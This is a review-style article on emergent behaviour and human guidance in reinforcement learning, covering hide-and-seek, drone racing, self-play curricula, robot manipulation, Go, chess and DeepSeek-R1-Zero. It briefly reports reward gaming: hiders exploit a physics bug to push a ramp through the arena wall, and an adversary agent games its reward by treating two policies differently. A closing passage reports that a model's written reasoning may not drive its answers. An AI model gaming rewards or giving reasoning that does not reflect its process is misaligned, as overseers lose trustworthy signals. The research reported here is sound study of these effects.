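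In a variant of the game, the seekers had to collect food pellets and the hiders had to protect them. The hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, then wall them in with boxes. This also surprised the researchers, who had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. The researchers had penalized the hiders for going near the outer walls during the main phase of the game. When they removed this penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers in half the training time.

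### What the designers of the game supplied

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* that early versions of the arena had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for the whole game. The designers then enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it. In the published version, agents lose 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square. Later, the hiders found that they could get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, which forced it through the outer wall. The designers had hoped for strategies that a human player might try, but this one depended on an error in the simulated physics.

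People also chose which objects the agents could move, how locking worked and how long the hiders had to prepare. More stages appeared when the arenas were more varied. With random rooms and walls, all six stages appeared even in games between one hider and one seeker. Without walls, larger teams reached only four stages, and one-on-one games reached two. In most of those one-on-one games, the hider ran away, using a box as a moving shield.

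The strategies that emerged also depended on the training method. During training, the critic had information about the whole arena that the agents lacked. When the researchers limited the critic to the agents' observations and used the same amount of compute, the agents never progressed beyond ramp use. Agents trained on much smaller batches of experience also never learned ramp defence.

Baker and colleagues compared competition in hide-and-seek with a novelty bonus based on visit counts. Agents given the bonus moved the boxes a lot when it rewarded only new box positions, but much less when it covered everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. The bonus therefore worked well only if a person had picked out the interesting part of the state, and competition didn't require that step.

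The skills learned in hide-and-seek did not transfer well to other tasks. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five new tasks, and on three of them these agents did slightly better than agents trained from scratch or first trained to seek novelty. On the two construction tasks, agents taken from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as those from later stages. Learning to build a shelter evidently helped them little when they had to put boxes in specified places. The researchers also thought the game was too limited and would probably never produce more than the six stages.

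Forts and ramps have since reappeared in a different version of the game. In *AgentGarten* (2026), the agents see only first-person images generated by a neural network. One hider blocked an entrance with a barrier panel. A seeker carried a ramp to an inner wall and climbed over. When a first leap fell short, a seeker moved the ramp closer and tried again. These agents learn so differently from those of 2019 that their episode counts can't be compared. But the recurrence of these strategies suggests that they depend more on the game and its objects than on one learning algorithm.

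### Racing with and without an opponent

Racing can show how much an opponent contributes because an agent can learn to race with or without one, whereas hide-and-seek always needs an opponent. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained simulated drones to fly through a series of gates, either alone or against another learner, using the same reward formula in both cases. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind the opponent and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and sharp rotation.

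On the harder of two tracks, with obstacles added, the drone trained alone completed none of its 50 three-lap runs. The drone trained against an opponent also learned to race on that track, and it won 91% of its simulated races on average across all tracks and rivals.

The researchers also tested the usual dense reward, which a drone receives for getting closer to the next gate. Drones trained with this reward completed 98% to 100% of their runs on open tracks but none on tracks with obstacles. The obstacles forced a drone to fly away from the gate before approaching it, and the reward penalised moving away.

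Competition also produced blocking and caution, though the reward had no term for either. In one race between real drones, the leader flew wide into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. In simulation, the competitive policy reached 9.9 metres per second against an active opponent but only 8.7 after the opponent had crashed, when it could collect its points without taking risks.

The reward, which Pasumarti and colleagues describe as sparse, gives more guidance than a reward for winning alone, because people placed the gates in order as intermediate targets and attached points to them. Training against one opponent left the policy vulnerable to others. In three real races against a drone trained with a different reward, the competitive policy crashed every time, twice while clearly ahead.

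### When neither side can win yet

Agents learn little from competition if random play almost never produces a winner. The hide-and-seek agents avoided this problem because they received a reward at every step after the preparation phase. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) addresses the problem in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player tries to capture the other's base on a mostly hidden map. The agent received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no rewards for partial progress and no human games to imitate. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

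In the full game, the bases are at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent rarely finds the enemy's base by chance. The researchers therefore started training with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance over five stages. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 test games against a player making random moves. Self-play provided opponents of the right strength, but people still had to design this sequence of starting positions so that the agent could get its first wins.

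### One agent sets goals for another

In asymmetric self-play, one agent's job is to set tasks for another, whereas agents in the games described so far do this only as a side effect of trying to win. In *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) used two policies, named Alice and Bob, that control identical simulated robot arms. Alice moves objects on a table for a fixed number of steps, and the final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Bob starts from the same arrangement Alice did and tries to reach that goal.

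One agent, Alice, sets a goal by arranging objects, and another, Bob, tries to reproduce the arrangement. Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails and 1 point for any valid goal. Bob earns 1 point for each object in the right place and 5 more when all of them are. Alice cannot earn points by setting impossible goals, because every goal is an arrangement Alice has just produced. As Bob improves, Alice has to find harder goals to keep earning the 5 points.

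When Bob fails, the program also trains Bob to imitate the recording of Alice's turn, so Bob learns from demonstrations that no person has to provide.

The researchers compared self-play with four ways of training a policy directly on the test tasks. These tasks were pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking one or two blocks. In self-play, Bob never trained directly on them.

| Training | Result |
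|---|---|
| No curriculum | No progress |
| Goals start close to the blocks and move away; rotation gradually matters more | Learned to push and flip a single block |
| Lifting and stacking goals become gradually more common | Learned none of the skills |
| All the hand-designed curricula together | Never learned to pick up or stack blocks |
| Asymmetric self-play | Learned all four skills |

Plappert and colleagues report that they spent considerable time improving the hand-designed curricula. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of Alice's choice of goals, because only Bob had demonstrations to imitate. When the researchers switched off the imitation, Bob failed every test task too. Self-play may have outperformed the curricula largely because it generated demonstrations. A fairer test would give the policies trained on hand-designed curricula demonstrations of equal quality.

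Alice also found goals that were not among the test tasks, such as lifting several blocks at once and building a tower while steadying it with the arm. Bob eventually learned to reproduce them with the help of imitation. People still limited the goals Alice could set. A goal was invalid if no object had moved or if one had fallen off the table, and Alice lost 3 points for leaving an object outside the area that the arm could reach and the camera could see. The method also needs a simulator that can return the objects to exactly where they were before Alice's turn.

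Curricula made by agents can fail if the agents' incentives are wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which one agent, the adversary, disturbed a simulated robot's joints while two other policies took turns controlling it. The adversary's reward increased with the first policy's lead over the second. The researchers intended this to produce disturbances that were difficult but manageable. Instead, the adversary appeared to tell the two policies apart. It made the task easy for the first and pushed much harder against the second, and training failed even though the gap in scores grew.

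A model that gets no reward from the game can choose the training tasks. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), a model that handles both images and text analyses recordings of a team playing a StarCraft-based game and recommends an interesting task for it to practise next. People then don't have to design the curriculum, but their ideas about what is interesting still influence it, because such models learn from human writing and images.

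### Cooperation from one shared goal

Agents that work together don't create harder problems for one another the way competitors do, so something else must drive a team to improve. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave a whole team a single goal and trained it with contrastive reinforcement learning.

Each agent i chooses its action aᵢ from its own observation oᵢ, which usually covers only part of the scene. The critic scores that action by how close its representation is to that of the team's goal g:

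score = −‖φ(oᵢ, aᵢ) − ψ(g)‖

where the bars stand for the distance between the two vectors. Training works as it does for a single agent, except that the program pairs one agent's observation and action with a result that the team as a whole reached later. Each agent therefore learns which of its own actions tend to come before which collective results. All the agents use the same network weights, but they can still behave differently because they observe different things.

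The main tests were simulated battles based on the game StarCraft II, in which the goal was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. The table gives the highest win rate each method reached during training, averaged over five seeds. The two comparison methods, IPPO and MAPPO, are versions of PPO. In IPPO, each agent learns from its own observations, while MAPPO's critic receives more information about the battle during training.

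| Battle | Shared goal | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines on each side | 94% | 36% | 0% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 marines on each side | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The shared-goal team won nearly three times as often as MAPPO in the first battle and was the only one to win at all in the other four. MAPPO's 36% win rate probably does not describe a typical run, because its results varied widely between seeds. The standard deviation was 49 percentage points, which would fit two runs winning about 90% of their battles and three winning none.

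Nimonkar and colleagues also compared their method with MASER and LAGMA, two methods that help teams learn from sparse rewards by generating subgoals. In the battle with stalkers and zealots on both sides, the shared-goal team won 60% of the time by 5 million steps, while teams trained with the other two methods had hardly won at all. In another experiment on the same battle, the shared-goal team won only 33% of the time by 5 million steps and 82% by 8 million, so exactly how fast it learns is less clear than its advantage over the other methods.

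All the rival methods received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. In their original papers, they had also received bonuses for individual enemies and penalties for damage to their own side. The results therefore show that the shared-goal method performs much better when only winning is rewarded, but not that it would beat the same rivals if they had their usual rewards.

The choice of goal may also have helped. Total enemy health measures progress, and hindsight relabelling let the critic learn which actions came before a total of 80, 40 or 10, even in battles that the team lost. The rival methods received no reward for those intermediate results. To test whether the method depended on this choice, the researchers instead used the full set of observations as the goal, with every enemy's health set to zero and the other values copied from an arbitrary moment in an earlier battle. The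 team did even better, so the method did not need a person to single out enemy health in advance, although a person still had to specify in the goal that the enemies should be dead.

At first, the team's units fled from the enemy, ran into the edge of the map and died. Later they stood still and shot at approaching enemies. By 4 million steps, they had learned kiting (shooting, backing out of reach and shooting again) and focused fire (several units attacking the same enemy at once). By 8 million steps, they moved as a group and different types of unit fought differently. The units trained with IPPO still behaved more or less at random.

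Nimonkar and colleagues say that the team had tried several strategies by 2 million steps, before its first win. That cannot be true of every run, because in the experiment where the team learned more slowly, it was already winning 8% of its battles at 1 million steps. They suspect that the exploration has the same cause as in a single agent, but they did not test this by altering the representations. They found that adding noise or extra randomness to MAPPO's behaviour never produced a win in the battle with stalkers and zealots.

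They also replaced the critic's two networks with a single one and changed nothing else. The win rate at 8 million steps fell from 82% to 31%. Liu and colleagues had seen a similar drop with the robot arm, but they had also cut the batch size, so the team result is better evidence that separate representations matter.

The shared-goal method had a smaller advantage over MAPPO in a version of the game that randomises the units and their starting positions. MAPPO ended up with the better policy in teams of five, while the shared-goal method did better in teams of ten. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the random starts led the reward-based agents to explore more widely.

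## Robot manipulation learned from varied starting states

Yin and colleagues built a training method, OmniReset, on the idea that varied starting positions help an agent explore. It replaces demonstrations and curricula with episodes that start in many different situations, including some in which the task is almost finished.

The starting state can greatly affect how many attempts an agent needs to learn a task. In the earlier example of ten correct choices in a row, random guessing succeeds about once in a million attempts. If episodes instead begin at random points along the sequence, a tenth of them begin one choice from the end, where a guess is right a quarter of the time. Once the agent has learned the last choice, an episode that begins two choices from the end needs only one correct guess, and the same applies to each earlier choice in turn. If a single success were enough to learn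 each choice, the agent would need about 400 attempts.

### Four kinds of start

Before training, a program samples 1,000 ways for the gripper to hold the object. It also works out what "almost finished" looks like, by placing the object at the goal and knocking it loose with small random forces. For a peg, this produces a range of partly inserted positions. The program then generates four kinds of starting state:

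- Reaching: the object lies somewhere on the table and the gripper is anywhere in the workspace. From here the agent has to do the whole task.
- Near object: the object lies on the table and the gripper is at one of the sampled grasps, slightly displaced, with its fingers open or closed at random.
- Stable grasp: the gripper already holds the object somewhere in the air.
- Near goal: the object is in one of the almost finished positions, with the gripper close to it.

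Some random combinations are physically impossible, and starting from them can make the simulator behave erratically. The program rejects states in which things overlap, runs the simulator for a few steps to let everything settle, and keeps only the states that remain valid. Each training episode starts from a state drawn uniformly from this collection. Nobody puts the states in order or tells the agent how to get from one to another.

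### One reward for every task

The shared reward keeps the same weights for every task. At each step, the agent receives

1 if the object is in place, within set limits on position and angle

+ 0.1 × ½[exp(−x/σ) + exp(−θ/σ)]

+ 0.1 × [1 − tanh(d/σ)]

where x is the object's distance from the goal, θ is its error in angle, d is the gripper's distance from the object, and σ sets how quickly each term fades. Small penalties discourage large or jerky movements, and a penalty of 100 applies if the robot gets into an invalid state. Apart from the penalties, an agent that holds its gripper beside the object without finishing the task earns at most 0.2 per step, while a finished task earns at least 1.

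The second and third terms reward partial progress, and Yin and colleagues describe the second as a dense shaping signal in their paper, so the claim of "no reward shaping" on their project page is too strong. They found that moderate changes to the weights made little difference, and they attribute most of the success to the starting states. They do not report a run without the two terms, so it is unclear whether varied starts could replace them entirely.

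Yin and colleagues trained the agent with PPO in more than 64,000 copies of the simulator at once. They argue that the large batches this produces keep the policy from forgetting what it has learned near the goal while its attempts from other starts are still failing. The agent learned to succeed from states near the goal first and from more distant ones later, as in the arithmetic above. The researchers call this an emergent curriculum because the order came from the learning process rather than a schedule.

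### Flipping, pressing and trying again

The tasks included inserting a drawer into a cabinet, screwing a leg into a table and putting a peg in a hole. In the drawer task, the final policy never grips the drawer firmly. It flips the drawer, repeatedly if necessary, and pushes it in. In the leg task, the arm picks up the leg, presses it against the table to get a better grip, then twists it into its hole. The peg policy can use the hole itself to turn the peg to the right angle. If an insertion fails, the arm tries again.

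Some of the drawer policy's training episodes began with the drawer already in a stable grasp, which ought to favour lifting. Others began with the gripper touching the drawer from many directions, sometimes with its fingers closed, which made pushing easy to discover too. A wide enough range of starting states can apparently help an agent without committing it to one method.

The random seed also affected the strategy, as it did with the flicked block. Some peg policies learned to drop the peg above the hole and grasp it again at a better angle. This worked in simulation but needed precise timing and tended to fail on a real robot. Yin and colleagues therefore trained several policies with different seeds, added random noise to their actions, and chose the one that performed best with the noise. This selection probably removes some of the stranger strategies before they reach a real robot.

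### Which parts of the method matter

In simulation, Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset with three methods that each received 100 successful demonstrations. One added an imitation term to PPO, another rewarded the agent for following a recorded movement, and the third started episodes from points along the recordings, chosen according to the agent's success. All three made some progress when the object always started within the same 2 cm square. They struggled when it could start anywhere in a 40 by 30 cm area, which is 300 times as large. On the table-leg task, they could often finish from a start near the goal but could not do the whole task.

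There was only about one demonstration for every 12 square centimetres of the larger area, so the comparison does not show how these methods would perform with many more.

Two further experiments used the harder version of the leg task. In one, with fewer parallel simulators, the agent made progress from near-goal starts but did not master the full task. The researchers changed the batch size along with the number of simulators, so the result could reflect the amount of data in each update as much as its variety. The other experiment tested variety more directly by sampling grasps from a narrower part of the leg, and the agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often.

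### From simulation to a real arm

The trained policy requires the exact position of every object as input, which a camera does not supply. Yin and colleagues recorded 80,000 simulated episodes of the policy, together with rendered camera images, and trained a second network to imitate it from the images. They then ran this second network, which had learned only from simulated demonstrations, on a real arm without further training.

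Yin and colleagues tested this camera policy on three real tasks and compared it with a policy trained to imitate 100 real demonstrations.

| Success rate | Peg | Table leg | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, simulation | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Camera policy, simulation | 55% | 44% | 84% |
| Camera policy, real robot | 85% | 56% | 15% |
| Camera policy, real robot, first try only | 22% | 44% | 6% |
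| Imitation of 100 real demonstrations, real robot | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The last two policies in the comparison were trained on data from different sources, and one had 800 times as many examples as the other. The result shows the practical advantage of a simulator, which produced the 80,000 episodes in about 24 hours on one graphics card. It does not show that a simulated example is more useful for training than a human one.

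Retrying accounts for most of the success with the peg. The robot inserted it in 35 of 41 attempts, but only 9 of those worked the first time. An attempt counted as a failure only if a person had to step in. The robot also had some help from a hand-written rule: if the arm had barely moved for two seconds, the program opened the gripper for one second. That rule may have produced some of the recoveries, so the real-robot figures overstate what the policy had learned about retrying. (The policy also retries in simulation.)

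The drawer result fell from 84% in simulation to 15% on the real robot. Yin and colleagues explain that flipping a drawer is sensitive to small control errors. Flicking the block might also work less well on a real robot for the same reason.

### The guidance that remains

OmniReset still relies on a good deal of human knowledge. Its four kinds of starting state reflect a human understanding that manipulation consists of approaching an object, touching it, holding it and fitting it into place. The grasp sampler adds more such knowledge, and Yin and colleagues expect it to have trouble with complicated shapes. They also allowed larger movements in one direction of wrist rotation to encourage the twisting that the leg task needs.

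The researchers used two gradual schedules to prepare a policy for the real robot. They first trained it with frictionless joints and no motor delay, then moved step by step towards the real arm's values as the policy succeeded. They also gradually reduced the size of the arm's movements. They argue that neither schedule is a curriculum over behaviours, because the policy can already do the task when the schedule begins. However, the friction schedule still moves from an easier problem to a harder one, and training with realistic friction from the start often failed. The researchers used neither schedule for the simulation results.

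The workspace needed preparation too. The team stuck the peg's hole and the tabletop to the bench, put a bracket behind the cabinet, and cut a mat so the bottom of the drawer lined up with the surface. The success rate excludes attempts in which the robot tore one of the stuck-down parts loose.

### Hands with more fingers

OmniReset's gripper has two fingers, which limits how it can hold objects. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) describes an earlier experiment with Dactyl, a controller for a human-like robot hand. The hand had to turn a block in its palm until a requested face was showing. OpenAI trained the controller entirely in simulation, without human demonstrations, and it discovered several grasps that people use, such as a fingertip pinch and a three-fingered tripod.

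Dactyl pinched with its thumb and little finger, whereas people usually use the thumb and the index or middle finger. The robot's little finger is more flexible than its other fingers. Dactyl learned its grasps without being taught them, and both their similarities to human grasps and their differences probably came from how its hand compares with a human hand.

OpenAI's researchers did supply a varied simulator, randomising the physical properties of the simulated hand and block so that the controller would cope with a real hand whose exact properties nobody knew. This raised the training needed from about 3 years of simulated experience to about 100, which the computers completed in 50 hours. The real hand then managed a median of 13 successful rotations in a row, compared with none without this variation. Choosing what to vary took some knowledge of the task. A controller trained on a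 ball managed only a few rotations, perhaps because the team had not randomised the properties that affect rolling.

In *ADEPT*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) have since trained robot hands to pick up a peg, turn it and insert it into a hole, using camera images and no human demonstrations. They report that training produced movements that would be hard for a person to demonstrate. Each hand took 5 to 10 seconds per task, compared with 20 to 70 seconds for a two-fingered gripper that had to put the object down in a fixture and grasp it again.

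Unlike OmniReset, their approach gets its variety from a general task. The agent first practises moving simple shapes to requested positions, then adapts to the peg. For one of the two robots, this practice amounted to 228 years of simulated experience. The difficulty rose automatically as the agent succeeded, and gravity increased from zero to its normal strength.

### Whether the order of training matters

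Yin and colleagues found that varied starts made a curriculum unnecessary, but *Gen2Dex* (2026) found that varied starts worked better with one. Its simulated hands learn from AI-generated videos of a task. The method solved nine out of ten tasks when training episodes started near the end of the demonstration and later episodes started progressively earlier. It solved five when episodes started at random points in the demonstration, and two when they all started at the beginning. The two findings are compatible, because points along a demonstration cover far fewer situations than OmniReset's collection, and order may matter less when there are enough starts of every kind.

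A curriculum can also change which skills the agent ends up with. Ojaghi, Mir and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum is more influential than haptic feedback when learning object manipulation*, trained a simulated three-fingered hand to lift a ball and spin it. The reward at each step was

0.51 × (speed of rotation) − 0.49 × (distance from the desired height)

and the researchers could switch either term off. They divided training into two halves of 1,000 episodes and tried five sequences of rewards, each with 60 random seeds, both with and without touch sensors in the fingertips.

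Two of the sequences ended by rewarding only one skill and, as expected, favoured it. The other three are more informative because they differed only in the first half, which rewarded lifting, rotation or both. All three rewarded both skills throughout the second half, but the hands still finished with different mixtures of the two. Hands that began with both rewards rotated the ball more than hands that began with rotation alone. Progress usually levelled off within about 250 episodes in each half, so a little more training would probably not have removed the differences.

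Touch sensors had a smaller and less consistent effect than the sequence of rewards. Ojaghi and colleagues think this suggests that a curriculum affects which outcome the agent reaches, as well as how fast it learns. They used 60 seeds per condition, so their results are stronger evidence that guidance affects what an agent learns than the flicked-block experiments. But they measured amounts of lifting and rotation, not whether guidance removes an unusual method. The ball could also move only within a vertical plane, and they did not test a real hand.

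Starting with the full problem did not hold the agent back, although the usual advice is to begin with simpler parts. The result agrees with Yin and colleagues on this point.

### Lighter forms of human help

Other recent systems avoid recorded robot demonstrations but let people specify the task another way. In *SimToolReal*, Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to move randomly generated tool shapes to random positions. To use a real hammer or brush, the robot follows a series of tool positions taken from a video of a person doing the job, and the policy generates the finger movements. In 120 trials on 24 real tasks, it needed no training on the particular tools.

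The reward includes one term for grasping the tool and another for bringing it closer to the goal than it has been before. Moving the tool back and forth therefore adds no extra reward, which avoids the problem of the bicycle that collected rewards by riding in circles.

Yin and colleagues had left open whether their method would work with multi-fingered hands, where stable grasps are harder to compute. *Dex-One2Many* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined varied starting states with human video. A model that handles images and text uses one video to list the relations that must hold at each stage, such as "hand holds brush" and then "toy is in dustpan". A program then generates many starting states that satisfy each stage, with different grasps and positions, and training episodes start from each stage equally often. On a real hand, the policies succeeded 75% of the time from arrangements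 not shown in the video. The next-best method, which stayed closer to the recorded movements, succeeded 4% of the time.

The video reintroduces subgoals, and each stage has its own dense reward. But the video does not specify the grasp or the path, and the comparison suggests that this is why the policy can handle new arrangements. Human help seems to restrict an agent less when it specifies the conditions to achieve than when it prescribes a movement.

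In *PlayPolicy*, He, Dou and colleagues (2026) argue for recording human movements, provided the person has no task in mind. A person wearing a sensor glove steers a robot hand and plays with a cube for about 15 minutes. One network learns to imitate this play, then keeps playing by itself for hours. A second network learns from the resulting data to predict how a movement will affect the cube. To turn the cube to a requested orientation, the program samples 1,024 short movements from the first network, predicts their results with the second, and carries out the beginning of the best one.

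In simulation, this method brought the cube within 34 degrees of the target in 91% of trials after 701,000 steps of experience. PPO never succeeded with that much experience, but reached 87% after 344 million steps, about 490 times as many. PPO was more precise, though. With a limit of 23 degrees, it still succeeded in 87% of trials, while the play-based method fell to 73%.

In tests on a real hand, random rotation at the same average speed as the human play came within 34 degrees of the target in 11% of trials. The play network did so in 38% of trials without planning and 90% with it. The person apparently passed on useful ways of touching and regripping the cube, as well as the habit of keeping it moving.

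He and colleagues argue that robots should not have to discover such contact through rewards for novelty, because those rewards do not favour the safe, sustained handling that dexterity requires. They have not yet tested this argument, and their conclusion lists a comparison with curiosity-based exploration among the results still to be added. It also describes the evidence from the real hand as provisional. They do not compare play with varied starting states, the other way of giving an agent early practice at contact. One clear advantage of play is that it works on a physical robot, where nobody can start thousands of episodes with an object already in mid-air.

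## Board games and language models trained without human examples

Robot experiments with and without human examples usually differ in other ways too, so the effect of the examples is hard to isolate. Researchers have trained similar programs for the board game Go both ways, and similar language models too. However, a Go program can begin with random weights and the rules of the game, while a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins.

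### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to control more territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned to predict human experts' moves, improved through self-play, and in March 2016 beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced a successor that used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works.

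A single network looks at a position and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and a forecast of who will win, from −1 to 1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. At each position in a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average forecast from simulations that tried the move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 tries and an average forecast of 0.1, so it scores about 0.17. Move B has a probability of only 0.1, but its 20 tries gave an average forecast of 0.3, so it scores about 0.35. The search tries B next, although the network initially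 favoured A.

If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations, the program plays it with a probability of 75%. (This applies to the first 30 moves of a game. After that, the program always plays the most-tried move.) Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result of the game, v is the forecast, π is the search's probability for each move and p is the network's. In the example, the network's probability for B rises from 0.1 towards 0.75. The next search starts from this better guess and can find a better move still. The search thus improves the policy, and the policy guides the search. The final network was far weaker without search, with a rating of 3,055 compared with 5,185. On this scale, a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games.

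As in other self-play, the opponent improves along with the program. The program also adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so it sometimes tries moves to which the network gave a low probability.

People supplied the rules, the scoring method, a network shaped to fit the board, and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original, along with a great deal of computing power. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) puts DeepMind's main reported Go run at about 41 years of work for a single one of its specialised chips. The paper's own program learned with much less computing power, and did significantly better when people added some game-specific inputs. Search during training is not essential. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program without it, and without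 human data, on seven graphics processors for five months and reached roughly AlphaGo's level.

### Playing better while predicting people worse

To measure the effect of human examples, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design to imitate moves from an online collection of human games. They then tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on. The human-trained network predicted the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training. But the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training.

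The self-taught network was better at forecasting who would win the professional games, with an error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. (Calling every game even would give 0.25. One sentence in the manuscript reports this comparison the other way round, but the measured errors favour the self-taught network.)

Silver and colleagues suggest that the self-taught program may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. Its scores for predicting professionals' moves are weak evidence for this, because a position can have several good moves and even the human-trained network missed nearly half of the professionals' choices. The self-taught program chose the professional's move about half the time without any human examples, which is at least as striking. A larger network that trained for 40 days was much stronger and agreed with professionals slightly more often, at 51.3%.

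The human-trained network was also trained only to imitate, and its training games were played by amateurs. AlphaGo Master is a better test of whether human examples help at the start. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but it lost 89–11 to the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. Master also used hand-designed inputs, so its human examples may not explain the whole difference, but they clearly weren't necessary to reach Master's level.

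The opening moves give more direct evidence of new strategies. Go players study joseki, established sequences of moves for the corners of the board. Silver and colleagues counted how often particular sequences appeared during the three-day run. The program found five that are common in professional play, including one called the small avalanche. After 10 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was a weak one. By 47 hours it was the "3-3 invasion", which professionals also play. The program later switched to a previously unknown variation.

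AlphaGo Zero also learned in an unusual order. Beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. These findings are better evidence of an unexpected method than the flicked block, because Go has a long record of how people normally play and the researchers counted the sequences. However, the counts come from one run, and a run with a different random seed might have settled on a different variation.

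### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that extended the approach to chess and shogi. The strongest chess programs of the time relied on extensive human tuning. AlphaZero started from the rules and used almost the same self-play loop as AlphaGo Zero. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the only difference in the loop was that AlphaZero always played with its newest network, whereas AlphaGo Zero switched to a new network only after it had beaten the old one.

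A program can win with moves that people don't understand, so winning alone doesn't show whether it has found an idea people could use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to four top grandmasters.

The researchers represented each concept as a vector in the internal representation of AlphaZero's network. To find one, they looked for the vector with the smallest total size that satisfied a set of conditions derived from the network and its search. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another AI agent could learn it and use it to choose moves. They then picked chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

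In one such position, most players would capture with a rook on the right-hand side of the board, where most of the activity is. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row, planning to regroup its pieces on the other side. Schut and colleagues report that only this plan keeps AlphaZero's advantage.

The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves themselves, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and then took another test. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves on the second test, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero has some knowledge that people lacked but can learn. They suspect that human players develop fixed ideas about which principles matter in which positions, while AlphaZero combines the same principles more freely.

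The test used only four grandmasters and a before-and-after comparison, so practice at this kind of puzzle could explain part of the improvement. It also measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the grandmasters later won more games. But the novelty filter makes it less likely that the concepts were just familiar chess ideas.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a model that the company DeepSeek had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly in English and Chinese. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, but the researchers skipped that step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model tried. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

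The model received problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, with instructions to write its reasoning before its answer. A program checked the final answer or ran the code against tests. The model was rewarded for being correct and for following the format, but not for the content of its reasoning.

For each problem, the model wrote 16 responses. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response's reward r with the others:

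A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and the format rewards are equal, each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update then makes every token in the correct responses more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. No person or program marks which steps of the reasoning were useful.

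On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Responses grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and more of them included checks and alternative approaches. At one point the model began using the word "wait" much more often. Partway through solving an equation, it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

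Some of the growth in response length depended on choices people made. Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200 of 10,400, and both length and accuracy jumped then. They also chose an algorithm that they say discourages long responses less than ordinary PPO does.

The model often mixed English and Chinese in the same response. Nobody had predicted this, but it may not have been a strategy. The model had learned both languages before reinforcement learning, and the reward didn't depend on which it used. But when the researchers later rewarded the model for using one language consistently, its performance fell slightly, so the mixing may have helped a little.

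A model that writes out checks may not have used them to reach its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested models trained this way by cutting their reasoning short to see whether the answer changed, and used a second model to judge whether the reasoning pointed to one answer. Rewarding correct answers was not enough to ensure that the reasoning affected the answer or that it pointed to only one.

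### Restoring some examples

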